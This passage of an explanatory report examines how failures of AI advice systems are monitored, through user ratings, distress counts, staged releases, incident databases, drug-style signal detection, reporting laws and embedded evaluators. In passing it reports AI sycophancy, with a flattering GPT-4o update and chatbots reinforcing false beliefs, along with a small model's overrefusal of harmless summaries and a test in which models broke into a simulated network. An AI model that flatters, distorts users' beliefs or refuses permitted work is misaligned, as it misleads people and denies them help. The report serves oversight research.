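Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was also above average in conversations with signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average in those with signs of actual distortion in value judgments or actions, probably because these signs often included regret.

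Ratings can therefore reveal a failure that users recognise, but they may hide one that users enjoy or don't notice. Suppose users have rated 10,000 conversations, of which 500 have potential for distortion, and they approve of 85% of those 500 and 80% of the others. Of the 1,975 conversations with a thumbs-down, 75 would have potential for distortion, or 3.8%. A reviewer would find a higher proportion by reading conversations at random, about 5% on average.

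A company comparing two versions of a model can also misread the same numbers. If a new version raises the share of risky conversations from 5% to 20%, overall approval rises from 80.25% to 81%, which looks like a small improvement. OpenAI made this kind of mistake when it trusted the A/B test of its flattering GPT-4o update (Section 2).

The ratings are limited evidence of what people want. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Some people may also prefer to be told what to do, and following advice isn't harmful in itself.

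Training on user approval could make the problem worse, so the researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 invented prompts, the model chose the best of up to 32 replies. Its choices were about as likely to support disempowerment as replies picked at random. The model therefore did not favor such replies, as users appeared to, but it did not meaningfully filter them out.

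### What caused the increase in 2025?

In the rated conversations, potential distortion became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the new models, because it took several months and signs of user vulnerability also increased.

People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. It may also be that as models made fewer basic mistakes, people had less reason to rate technical conversations, so a larger share of the rated conversations were personal. More of the ratings did come from high-risk subjects, but distortion also increased within those subjects, so the change of subject can't be the whole explanation. The researchers could not separate the remaining causes because they only observed what happened, without randomly assigning similar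 users to the old and new models.

### OpenAI's counts of people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the percentage of users who show signs of three kinds of distress in a given week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

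| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For suicidal planning, 0.15% of 800 million users is 1.2 million people. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. OpenAI's figures also can't be compared with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counted users and Anthropic counted conversations. If someone has 20 conversations in a week and mentions suicide in one, OpenAI's method would count that person, while Anthropic's would count only one of the 20 conversations.

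OpenAI warns that small differences in method can considerably change estimates of such rare events. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 0.16% of users, more than twice the true share, and about three in five of those flags will be wrong. OpenAI's post gives no error rates for its detector, so outsiders can't correct its estimates for such errors.

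These are also counts of people in distress, not of failed advice, since someone may show signs of mania and receive an excellent reply. OpenAI estimated that, in real use, an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in mental health conversations, 65% in those about self-harm and about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. But it did not publish the rates before or after the change, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. Whether a reply falls short is also a matter of judgment, and clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

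OpenAI defines a type of harm before measuring it, so these counts can show the scale of a known problem but are unlikely to reveal a new one. The company did use the work to add tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its routine release checks. It built these tests around cases its models were handling badly, according to an addendum to its safety report on GPT-5.

### Later updates and an outside test

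OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February. If the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning was still 0.15%, that group numbered about 1.35 million people a week. Neither this update nor OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) gives new rates, so the public can't tell whether the rates have changed.

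The May update addresses risks that a monitor can miss when it reads one conversation at a time. For example, a person might mention despair on Monday and ask an ordinary-looking question about medicines on Thursday. In rare, high-risk cases, OpenAI now has a model write short safety summaries of earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time. In tests on its default model, good responses to risks spread over several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes about people in a crisis. They cover only acute danger, so they would not connect a question about ibuprofen with one about blood pressure tablets a month earlier.

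Detecting danger helps only if someone responds in time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages they had to read.

In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that is supposed to notify parents automatically about dangerous conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of an American non-profit called Common Sense Media that reviews media for families, tested these alerts. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived.

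OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests were probably over by then. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, adds that Common Sense Media disputed this, saying that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough and that only accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations had produced an alert. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who sets up the feature because of a crisis that evening may not have working alerts until the next day.

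On the same day as the test results, OpenAI published its first figures on teenagers' use. Teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day, and nearly half of those who saw a reminder to take a break paused or stopped within five minutes. Without figures for similar teenagers who saw no reminder, the second figure doesn't show that the reminders worked, because many conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway.

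### Releasing a model in stages

A *staged release* gives a new model to a small share of users first, perhaps 1%, and then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. If a problem appears, a *rollback* restores the old model. Together they let developers test the model with real users while limiting how many people a failure can reach.

Suppose the old model gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations and the new model does so in two of every 10,000. After 10,000 conversations with the new model, the company would expect two dangerous answers instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After a million, it would expect 200 instead of 100, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. If those million conversations came from 1% of users, releasing the model to everyone would have produced about 20,000 dangerous answers in the same time.

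If the company chooses the first users at random, it can also answer the question about causes that Sharma and colleagues could not answer. The two groups would differ only by chance and in the model they used, so a clear difference in the rate of distorted conversations would be an effect of the model. The comparison would not show whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

Monitoring depends on measuring the right thing. Developers who track only ratings and return visits during a staged release will approve a flattering model, and with more confidence as the number of users grows. Anthropic took a more open-ended approach in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Its staff expected to have missed some risks, so they ran Clio on a large sample of the new conversations and used the results to adjust their safeguards.

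Some failures will get past even a well-measured first stage. A two-day trial can't reveal a delusion that takes six weeks to develop. Harm caused by many people following the same advice may not appear until the last stage. In the traffic example (Section 4), if only 1,000 drivers get the tip and switch to road B, the trip there takes 52.4 minutes, and each of them saves more than 15 minutes. The harm appears when the company gives the tip to all 100,000 drivers.

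### Confident errors that look like right answers

Monitoring also depends on something in the conversation distinguishing a bad answer from a good one. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested whether this holds for a small Apple model that runs on the user's device and that app developers can build into their products. Apple's servers don't moderate the model's answers, so the user is often the only person who can notice an error.

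The researchers asked the Apple model 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that doesn't exist. It answered 69% of them confidently instead of declining or pointing out the mistake. Three other small models did so between 7% and 26% of the time. The Apple model was too cautious with some other requests, refusing 18% of harmless requests to summarise a text. When asked to rate its confidence in its answers to factual questions, it averaged almost 99 out of 100, whether the answers were right or wrong.

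The team then took 3,019 confident short answers, of which 858 were right and 2,161 wrong, and measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, hedging words and stated confidence. Given one right and one wrong answer, a program trained on these features to identify correct answers ranked the right one higher only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The program looked only at style and stated confidence, so someone who knows the subject could still have spotted many of the errors. The questions were also mostly trivia, and the model is far weaker than the ones behind the main chatbots. The result applies most directly to users who ask because they don't know the answer, and to monitors that rely on tone. Such monitors could miss a wrong dose if it is stated fluently, however many conversations they read.

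Asking the same question several times worked better. When the model's answers differed, the researchers had it decline to answer. In one test, this cut confident answers to false-premise questions from 75% to 3%, and the share of correct answers among those it still gave rose from 43% to 83%. The method takes several times as much computing and leaves more questions unanswered. It also misses any error that the model repeats every time, such as always naming bromide as a substitute for chloride.

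### Privacy and the gaps that NIST found

More detailed monitoring would catch more failures but expose more of people's lives. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately because of privacy restrictions, so they could not see whether someone's dependence on Claude grew from month to month. Summaries also carry some risk, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information might be extracted from the summaries that Clio-like systems produce. Both of Anthropic's studies also concentrate on consumer accounts. Their published results would not cover a hospital's or law firm's chatbot that runs on Claude, although its users may be asking for the kind of advice that matters most.

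*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the American standards agency NIST, describes the problems people face when they try to monitor AI systems in use. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, whose participants included about 200 outside experts. The table lists some of the gaps and barriers it describes, with examples from AI systems that give advice.

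| Gap or barrier | Example in advice |
|---|---|
| Few reliable right answers to compare with | Nobody records what a pharmacist would have said about the ibuprofen. |
| Users' intentions are unclear | A question about replacing chloride may concern cleaning or food. |
| The company knows little about who is asking | A nurse and a child may type the same question about a dose. |
| Giving feedback takes effort | Most people close a pop-up survey without answering. |
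| Some effects take a long time to appear | A friendship fades over a year of confiding in a chatbot. |
| Harm may be spread too thinly to see in any one case | Thousands of drivers each lose a few minutes. |
| Developers can't easily follow open models | Someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer and asks it about a divorce. |

Rao and colleagues sorted these problems by type but did not measure how often each one causes a failure to go unnoticed. How people interact with AI systems made up a larger share of the comments in their workshops than of the published papers, and it produced the widest range of problems. This suggests that researchers may have neglected the topic.

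One participant expected automatic surveys to reach mainly unhappy people. Sharma and colleagues found high approval for conversations that might mislead people. If both are right, a company that relies on complaints will hear about rude or useless answers and miss many that are persuasive but misleading.

Participants also asked for more guidance on *field studies*, which follow people as they use a system in daily life. A company could ask a random sample of users for permission to contact them a month later and find out what they did with the advice. This would reveal some of what the transcript leaves out, but only what the users themselves know. The woman who took ibuprofen for three weeks, for example, might well report that her knee felt better and that the advice had been good.

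## How do reports of harm become findings?

A chatbot might recommend ibuprofen for a woman's knee pain, and the drug might damage her kidneys. If she thinks it helped her knee, she won't complain about the advice, so somebody else has to notice the harm. Her doctor is the most likely person to do so, but only if a blood test shows the damage, the doctor asks about over-the-counter tablets, and the woman mentions the chatbot. The doctor could then publish the case or write to the company that makes the chatbot. The woman might also sue, or a journalist might hear about the case.

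A single report shows only that something may have gone wrong once, but several similar reports suggest a pattern. To find out how much harm the advice causes, researchers have to compare people who received it with similar people who didn't.

| Step | What it adds | Why a harm may get no further |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Someone outside the household hears of it. | The user doesn't connect the harm with the chatbot. |
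| Case report, news story or lawsuit | The public gets a detailed account. | Doctors, reporters and lawyers prefer severe or unusual cases. |
| Database entry | Researchers can search for it. | Editors find no public source or no specific event. |
| Pattern | Similar cases appear together. | Editors have filed them under different headings. |
| Controlled study | Researchers can estimate the effect of the advice. | Nobody knows who received the advice. |

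The bromide case reached the second step because its symptoms were dramatic and the patient eventually mentioned ChatGPT.

### What the AI Incident Database accepts

The AI Incident Database is the public collection behind several of the risk lists in Section 1. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give its editors five questions to ask about each submission:

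1. Did a specific event happen?
2. Was an identifiable AI system involved?
3. Did the system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there real harm, or a credible near miss?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

To answer the third question, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system doesn't have to be the main cause. Editors don't decide whether an allegation is true, which is why many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

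For a chatbot's false answer to qualify, editors look for a consequence, such as a user relying on the answer or suffering psychological injury. If nobody relied on it, they usually treat it as a product error or an *issue*, the database's term for a hazard that has not yet led to a qualifying event.

A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. The woman's case might qualify if a pharmacist had stopped her from buying ibuprofen, but usually not if she had changed her mind after reading the chatbot's warning, because then a built-in safeguard would have worked.

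These rules exclude much of the best evidence about advice. Editors file a study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying particular events. The Oxford trial used invented medical scenarios, so it would not count as an incident. The messages that Claude users regretted sending would probably not qualify, since the published summary gives no names, dates or separate accounts. The traffic jam would not qualify if editors regarded a 40-minute delay as an ordinary inconvenience, and Atherton and McGregor warn them not to substitute scale for harm.

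### Why one count is ten times the other

By mid-November 2026 the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1828, though the exact count of incidents may differ. In early December the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards. The two collections find and define their entries differently, which explains much of the gap.

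The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a largely automatic process. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards events that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o classifies the rest. An *incident* has led to harm, directly or indirectly, while a *hazard* could plausibly do so. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common label becomes the event's final one. The OECD says that about 1,000 AI events a day yield around ten incidents or hazards, but elsewhere on the same page it gives an average of 30.

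The hazards dated 1 December 2026 included a forecast of collapsing asset prices, a credit rating agency's stress test and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. One entry, labelled an incident, combined real attacks on Canadian government networks with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. Editors at the AI Incident Database would normally exclude the forecast and the test.

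The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days and is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. A harm that reaches the news in March and the courts in October may therefore be counted twice. The four-day window works better for sudden events, such as car crashes, than for harms that develop over months, such as delusions.

### What the news leaves out

The OECD monitor currently takes its cases only from news articles, and the OECD describes incidents reported in the media as "only the tip of the iceberg". Editors at the AI Incident Database can also use court filings, official notices, company disclosures and some first-hand social media posts, but they still need a public source. Atherton and McGregor expect their collection to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and reporting in English. Harms inside private organisations or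 in routine administration are easier to miss.

The editors' own interests also affect the counts. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. Many involved political videos in Kosovo because Atherton had searched the local press there and worked backwards. The search preserved cases that few people abroad had noticed, but it doesn't show that Kosovo had an unusually high rate of AI harm.

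Only 11 of the 148 were in the group for chatbots and interpersonal, self-harm or violence risks. At least five of those 11 concerned killings, stabbings or an attempted stabbing. A stabbing brings police, a court case and reporters, whereas a wrong dose may lead only to another prescription, so these counts are not evidence that chatbots are more likely to contribute to a stabbing than to a wrong dose.

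Anyone who counted only the chatbot group would miss some failures of advice that were filed in other groups. The 19 entries about errors in formal records included reports of lawyers who had relied on invented court cases. A Meta system whose advice allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees was filed under AI agents.

Better classification could help researchers find such cases, but only if someone has reported the harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared how eight language models and expert reviewers classified the database's reports.

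Changes in news coverage are also a poor guide to changes in harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including health and child safety, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme can lose share because reporters lose interest in it or because another subject produces more stories. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) makes more promising use of biased records by comparing similar incidents that did and didn't receive a response from developers or others, to identify what prompts a response. This comparison still can't show how often companies respond to harms in general.

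### How drug regulators find a signal

Drug regulators also depend on people to report harm, and they know that many people don't. They collect reports from patients, clinicians and companies, then look for a *signal*, a possible link between a drug and an event that deserves investigation. One simple method is the *proportional reporting ratio*, or PRR. Applied to an AI system, it is

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

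Here *a* is the number of reports about the system that mention the event, and *b* is the number that don't. *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other systems.

Suppose a regulator has 400 reports about one chatbot, and 20 of them mention kidney injury. Of 3,000 reports about all other chatbots, 30 mention it. The shares are 5% and 1%, so the ratio is 5. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 2.9 to 8.7, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. The example easily meets the three criteria analysts often use to decide whether to investigate: a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports of the event, and a statistical test that suggests the difference is not just chance.

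Publicity alone could produce this ratio, so it does not show that the chatbot makes kidney injury five times as likely. Suppose the regulator had 384 reports about the chatbot, four of which mentioned kidney injury, roughly the same share as for the others. A newspaper then covers one of those four cases, and 16 readers realise that something similar happened to them. Their reports bring the total to 400, 20 of which mention kidney injury, although the chatbot is no more dangerous than before.

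A real signal can also disappear. If the company raises its prices and 1,600 customers complain about their bills, the 20 kidney reports become 1% of 2,000, and the ratio falls to 1 even though kidney problems are no less common. A chatbot popular with older people could also have a high ratio because its users take more medicines.

Undescribed failures are also hard to group, because someone has to decide which reports describe the same event before calculating the ratio. If reviewers file the 20 cases under five headings, such as high blood pressure, dizziness and wrong dose, each may contain only four. Drug regulators reduce this problem by using standard dictionaries of medical terms. AI has many risk taxonomies, but no equivalent dictionary in general use for what happened to the user.

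### From a signal to a cause

After finding a signal, drug-safety reviewers read the individual reports. They check whether the symptoms began after the patient took the drug, whether they improved when the patient stopped, and whether another illness or medicine could explain them. Researchers are building AI tools for this work, and *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) describes one. If the link still looks plausible, researchers can use medical records or a trial to compare people who took the drug with similar people who didn't.

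They can also check signal-finding methods against known side effects. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026) describes a collection for this purpose. The test needs dates because a method is much less useful if it finds a side effect only after doctors have recognised it. Developers could build a similar list of chatbot failures, starting with those in this report, such as flattery and reinforced delusions, to see which monitoring methods would have found them earliest.

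Three things make the drug regulators' approach harder to apply to AI advice.

**People outside the companies rarely know the exposure.** Prescription and sales records show roughly how many people take a drug, but outsiders seldom have a similar figure for how many people ask a chatbot about painkillers. Suppose the chatbot with 20 kidney reports has 100 million users and the others together have 10 million. It then has 0.2 kidney reports per million users, compared with 3 for the others. Its PRR is still 5, even though its rate of reports per user is 15 times lower. Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts to compare companies' safety without a defensible measure of exposure.

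A company can replace a chatbot's model, instructions or memory without changing the chatbot's name, whereas a tablet with the same name and strength normally contains the same active ingredient from one year to the next. Reports about "ChatGPT" from March and May 2025 may therefore describe quite different behaviour, and combining them could hide a failure that lasted only a few days.

Doctors routinely ask what medicines a patient takes, but they rarely ask about advice from a chatbot. This missing information limited the evidence from both the bromide case and the Danish health records (Section 3). A few questions on an admission form would help, though patients may have forgotten the conversation or be embarrassed to mention it.

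Bad advice from an AI is easier to test for than a drug reaction in one respect: a developer can send the same conversation to a model a thousand times without hurting anyone, while a doctor can't safely keep giving a patient a suspected drug. If the user has kept the transcript and the company has kept the exact version of the model, investigators can measure how often the bad answer appears. They can then add the missing fact about the woman's other medicines and see whether the answer improves. These tests can't establish what she did after reading the answer.

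### What users say for themselves

In 2025 several groups argued for collecting reports of AI harm more systematically. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called an adverse event reporting system a critical first step towards judging the costs and benefits of regulation. It pointed to American systems for reporting problems with medicines, vaccines and vehicles. Such a system can accept voluntary reports as well as mandatory ones, so a patient or relative could report harm without waiting for a company to notice it.

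Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) draws on a search of academic databases, news and technology journalism from November 2024 to July 2025. It covers 30 chatbots and many kinds of harm, from suicide to eating disorders. Its authors call the result "necessarily anecdotal", and they combine real harms with tests in which someone posed as a vulnerable user. They searched for phrases such as "mental health harms from chatbots", so they could find only harms that somebody had already linked to a chatbot. Their demand for continuous surveillance like that for medicines is reasonable, but a regulator couldn't use the report to determine which harms are most common.

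To get a larger sample of ordinary complaints, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, collected popular posts and comments about seven chatbots from 51 Reddit forums. The data covered November 2022 to June 2025. After removing duplicates, very short comments and posts that didn't name one of the chatbots, they had 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments.

The language model GPT-4.1-mini identified each reported problem and assigned it to one of seven categories based on NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI. It chose the same category as the researchers for 87% of 200 samples. The most common category was "valid and reliable", which covers wrong answers and other failures to do the job. Safety and fairness came up more often in discussions of GPT, privacy in discussions of Gemini, and security in discussions of Claude.

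These differences may reflect who uses each product, and which complaints other readers vote up, as much as the products themselves. The model also could not propose an eighth category beyond the seven it was given. But Li and colleagues also had it briefly describe each problem in its own words, and then grouped the descriptions by meaning. This second method could reveal an unfamiliar complaint within a familiar category.

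Users' accounts can include what happened after the conversation, which a company's logs often lack. But Li and colleagues searched for chatbots by name, so they would have missed any harm that the user never linked to one.

### Following people for long enough

A *follow-up study* avoids some of these gaps by recruiting people before anyone knows who will be harmed. The three-week study of flattery by Ibrahim and colleagues (Section 4) did this and could measure people's satisfaction with real social contact, which neither a transcript nor a news report would have revealed.

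Detecting rare physical harms takes much larger studies. Suppose one chatbot's users have a 1 in 1,000 chance of kidney injury over several months, and a worse chatbot doubles that risk. Researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need medical records, since most participants wouldn't know how well their kidneys were working.

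In a cheaper design, researchers could ask a few hundred patients with unexplained kidney damage, and a similar group without it, whether they had used a chatbot for advice about medicines. This works for rare harms because every patient in the first group already has the injury. But patients looking for an explanation may remember a chatbot conversation better than healthy people do, so researchers would want to check the answers against saved transcripts.

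Practitioners have also asked for guidance on monitoring incidents, and Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of incident information as a problem across every kind of monitoring. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These sources would broaden the evidence beyond the news, although court rulings would still overrepresent people with the money and energy to sue.

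### What companies have to report

Some companies already have a legal duty to report certain harms. The details of that duty determine whether a regulator would learn of an ordinary failure of advice.

The EU AI Act defines a *serious incident* mainly by its result, such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those the Act classes as having *systemic risk*, to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025.

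Article 73 separately requires providers of *high-risk* systems, such as software that sorts emergency patients, to report a serious incident, normally within 15 days of learning about it, or ten if someone has died. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A general chatbot doesn't usually become high-risk just because someone asks it about a sore knee.

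California's law on frontier models, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower. Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as help with weapons or an autonomous cyberattack, which don't include bad medical advice, no matter how many people follow it.

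California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. As passed in 2025, it requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for handling suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals is hard to interpret because it leaves out the suicidal users an operator failed to refer. If two operators each have 1,000 suicidal users, and one refers 900 of them while the other refers 300, the safer service reports three times as many referrals.

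The table applies these rules to three harms from earlier sections.

| Rule | Kidney injury from ibuprofen | A delusion that ends in hospital | A friendship ended by a chatbot's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, powerful general models | Yes, if serious and the developer learns of it | Probably, on the same conditions | No, unless it causes serious harm |
| EU, high-risk systems (from 2027–28) | Only if the system is high-risk | Only if the system is high-risk | Almost certainly not |
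| California SB 53 | No | No | No |
| California SB 243 | No | Only a crisis referral would be counted | No |

The EU's definition is the most useful for failures nobody has described yet, because harm to people's health could qualify even if a model caused it in a completely new way. Its weakness is that the developer has to find out about the injury and suspect that its model contributed. The developer does neither when the patient and her doctor blame the injury on her blood pressure.

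Regulators can also demand information without waiting for a report. The US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The agency is using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Such an inquiry can uncover harms outside any reporting category if the agency asks for the right documents. But it is a poor substitute for routine reporting, because companies can't supply records of harms they never heard about, and the public may not see what they hand over.

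### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, would have access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

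OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Embedding evaluators in AI companies improves on testing a finished model from outside, because they may be able to see warnings that managers overruled, such as testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update that flattered users, and tell the public about them. But unlike the bank examiners they have been compared to, these evaluators lack legal powers and work under agreements with the companies they assess.

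The agreed scope matters more for unexpected failures than the redactions do. Someone assigned to study whether a model deceives its developer may come across complaints about medical advice and have no time, expertise or permission to pursue them. A clause allowing evaluators to publish serious findings outside their assignment would help. Publishing how many people had used the feature in question would also help. Researchers need that number to calculate a rate, but a company might prefer to redact it as commercially sensitive.

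An evaluator with every internal record would still see only the woman's conversation about her knee, because her blood test is in the doctor's files. To connect the two, someone would need her permission to see both and a reason to ask for it.
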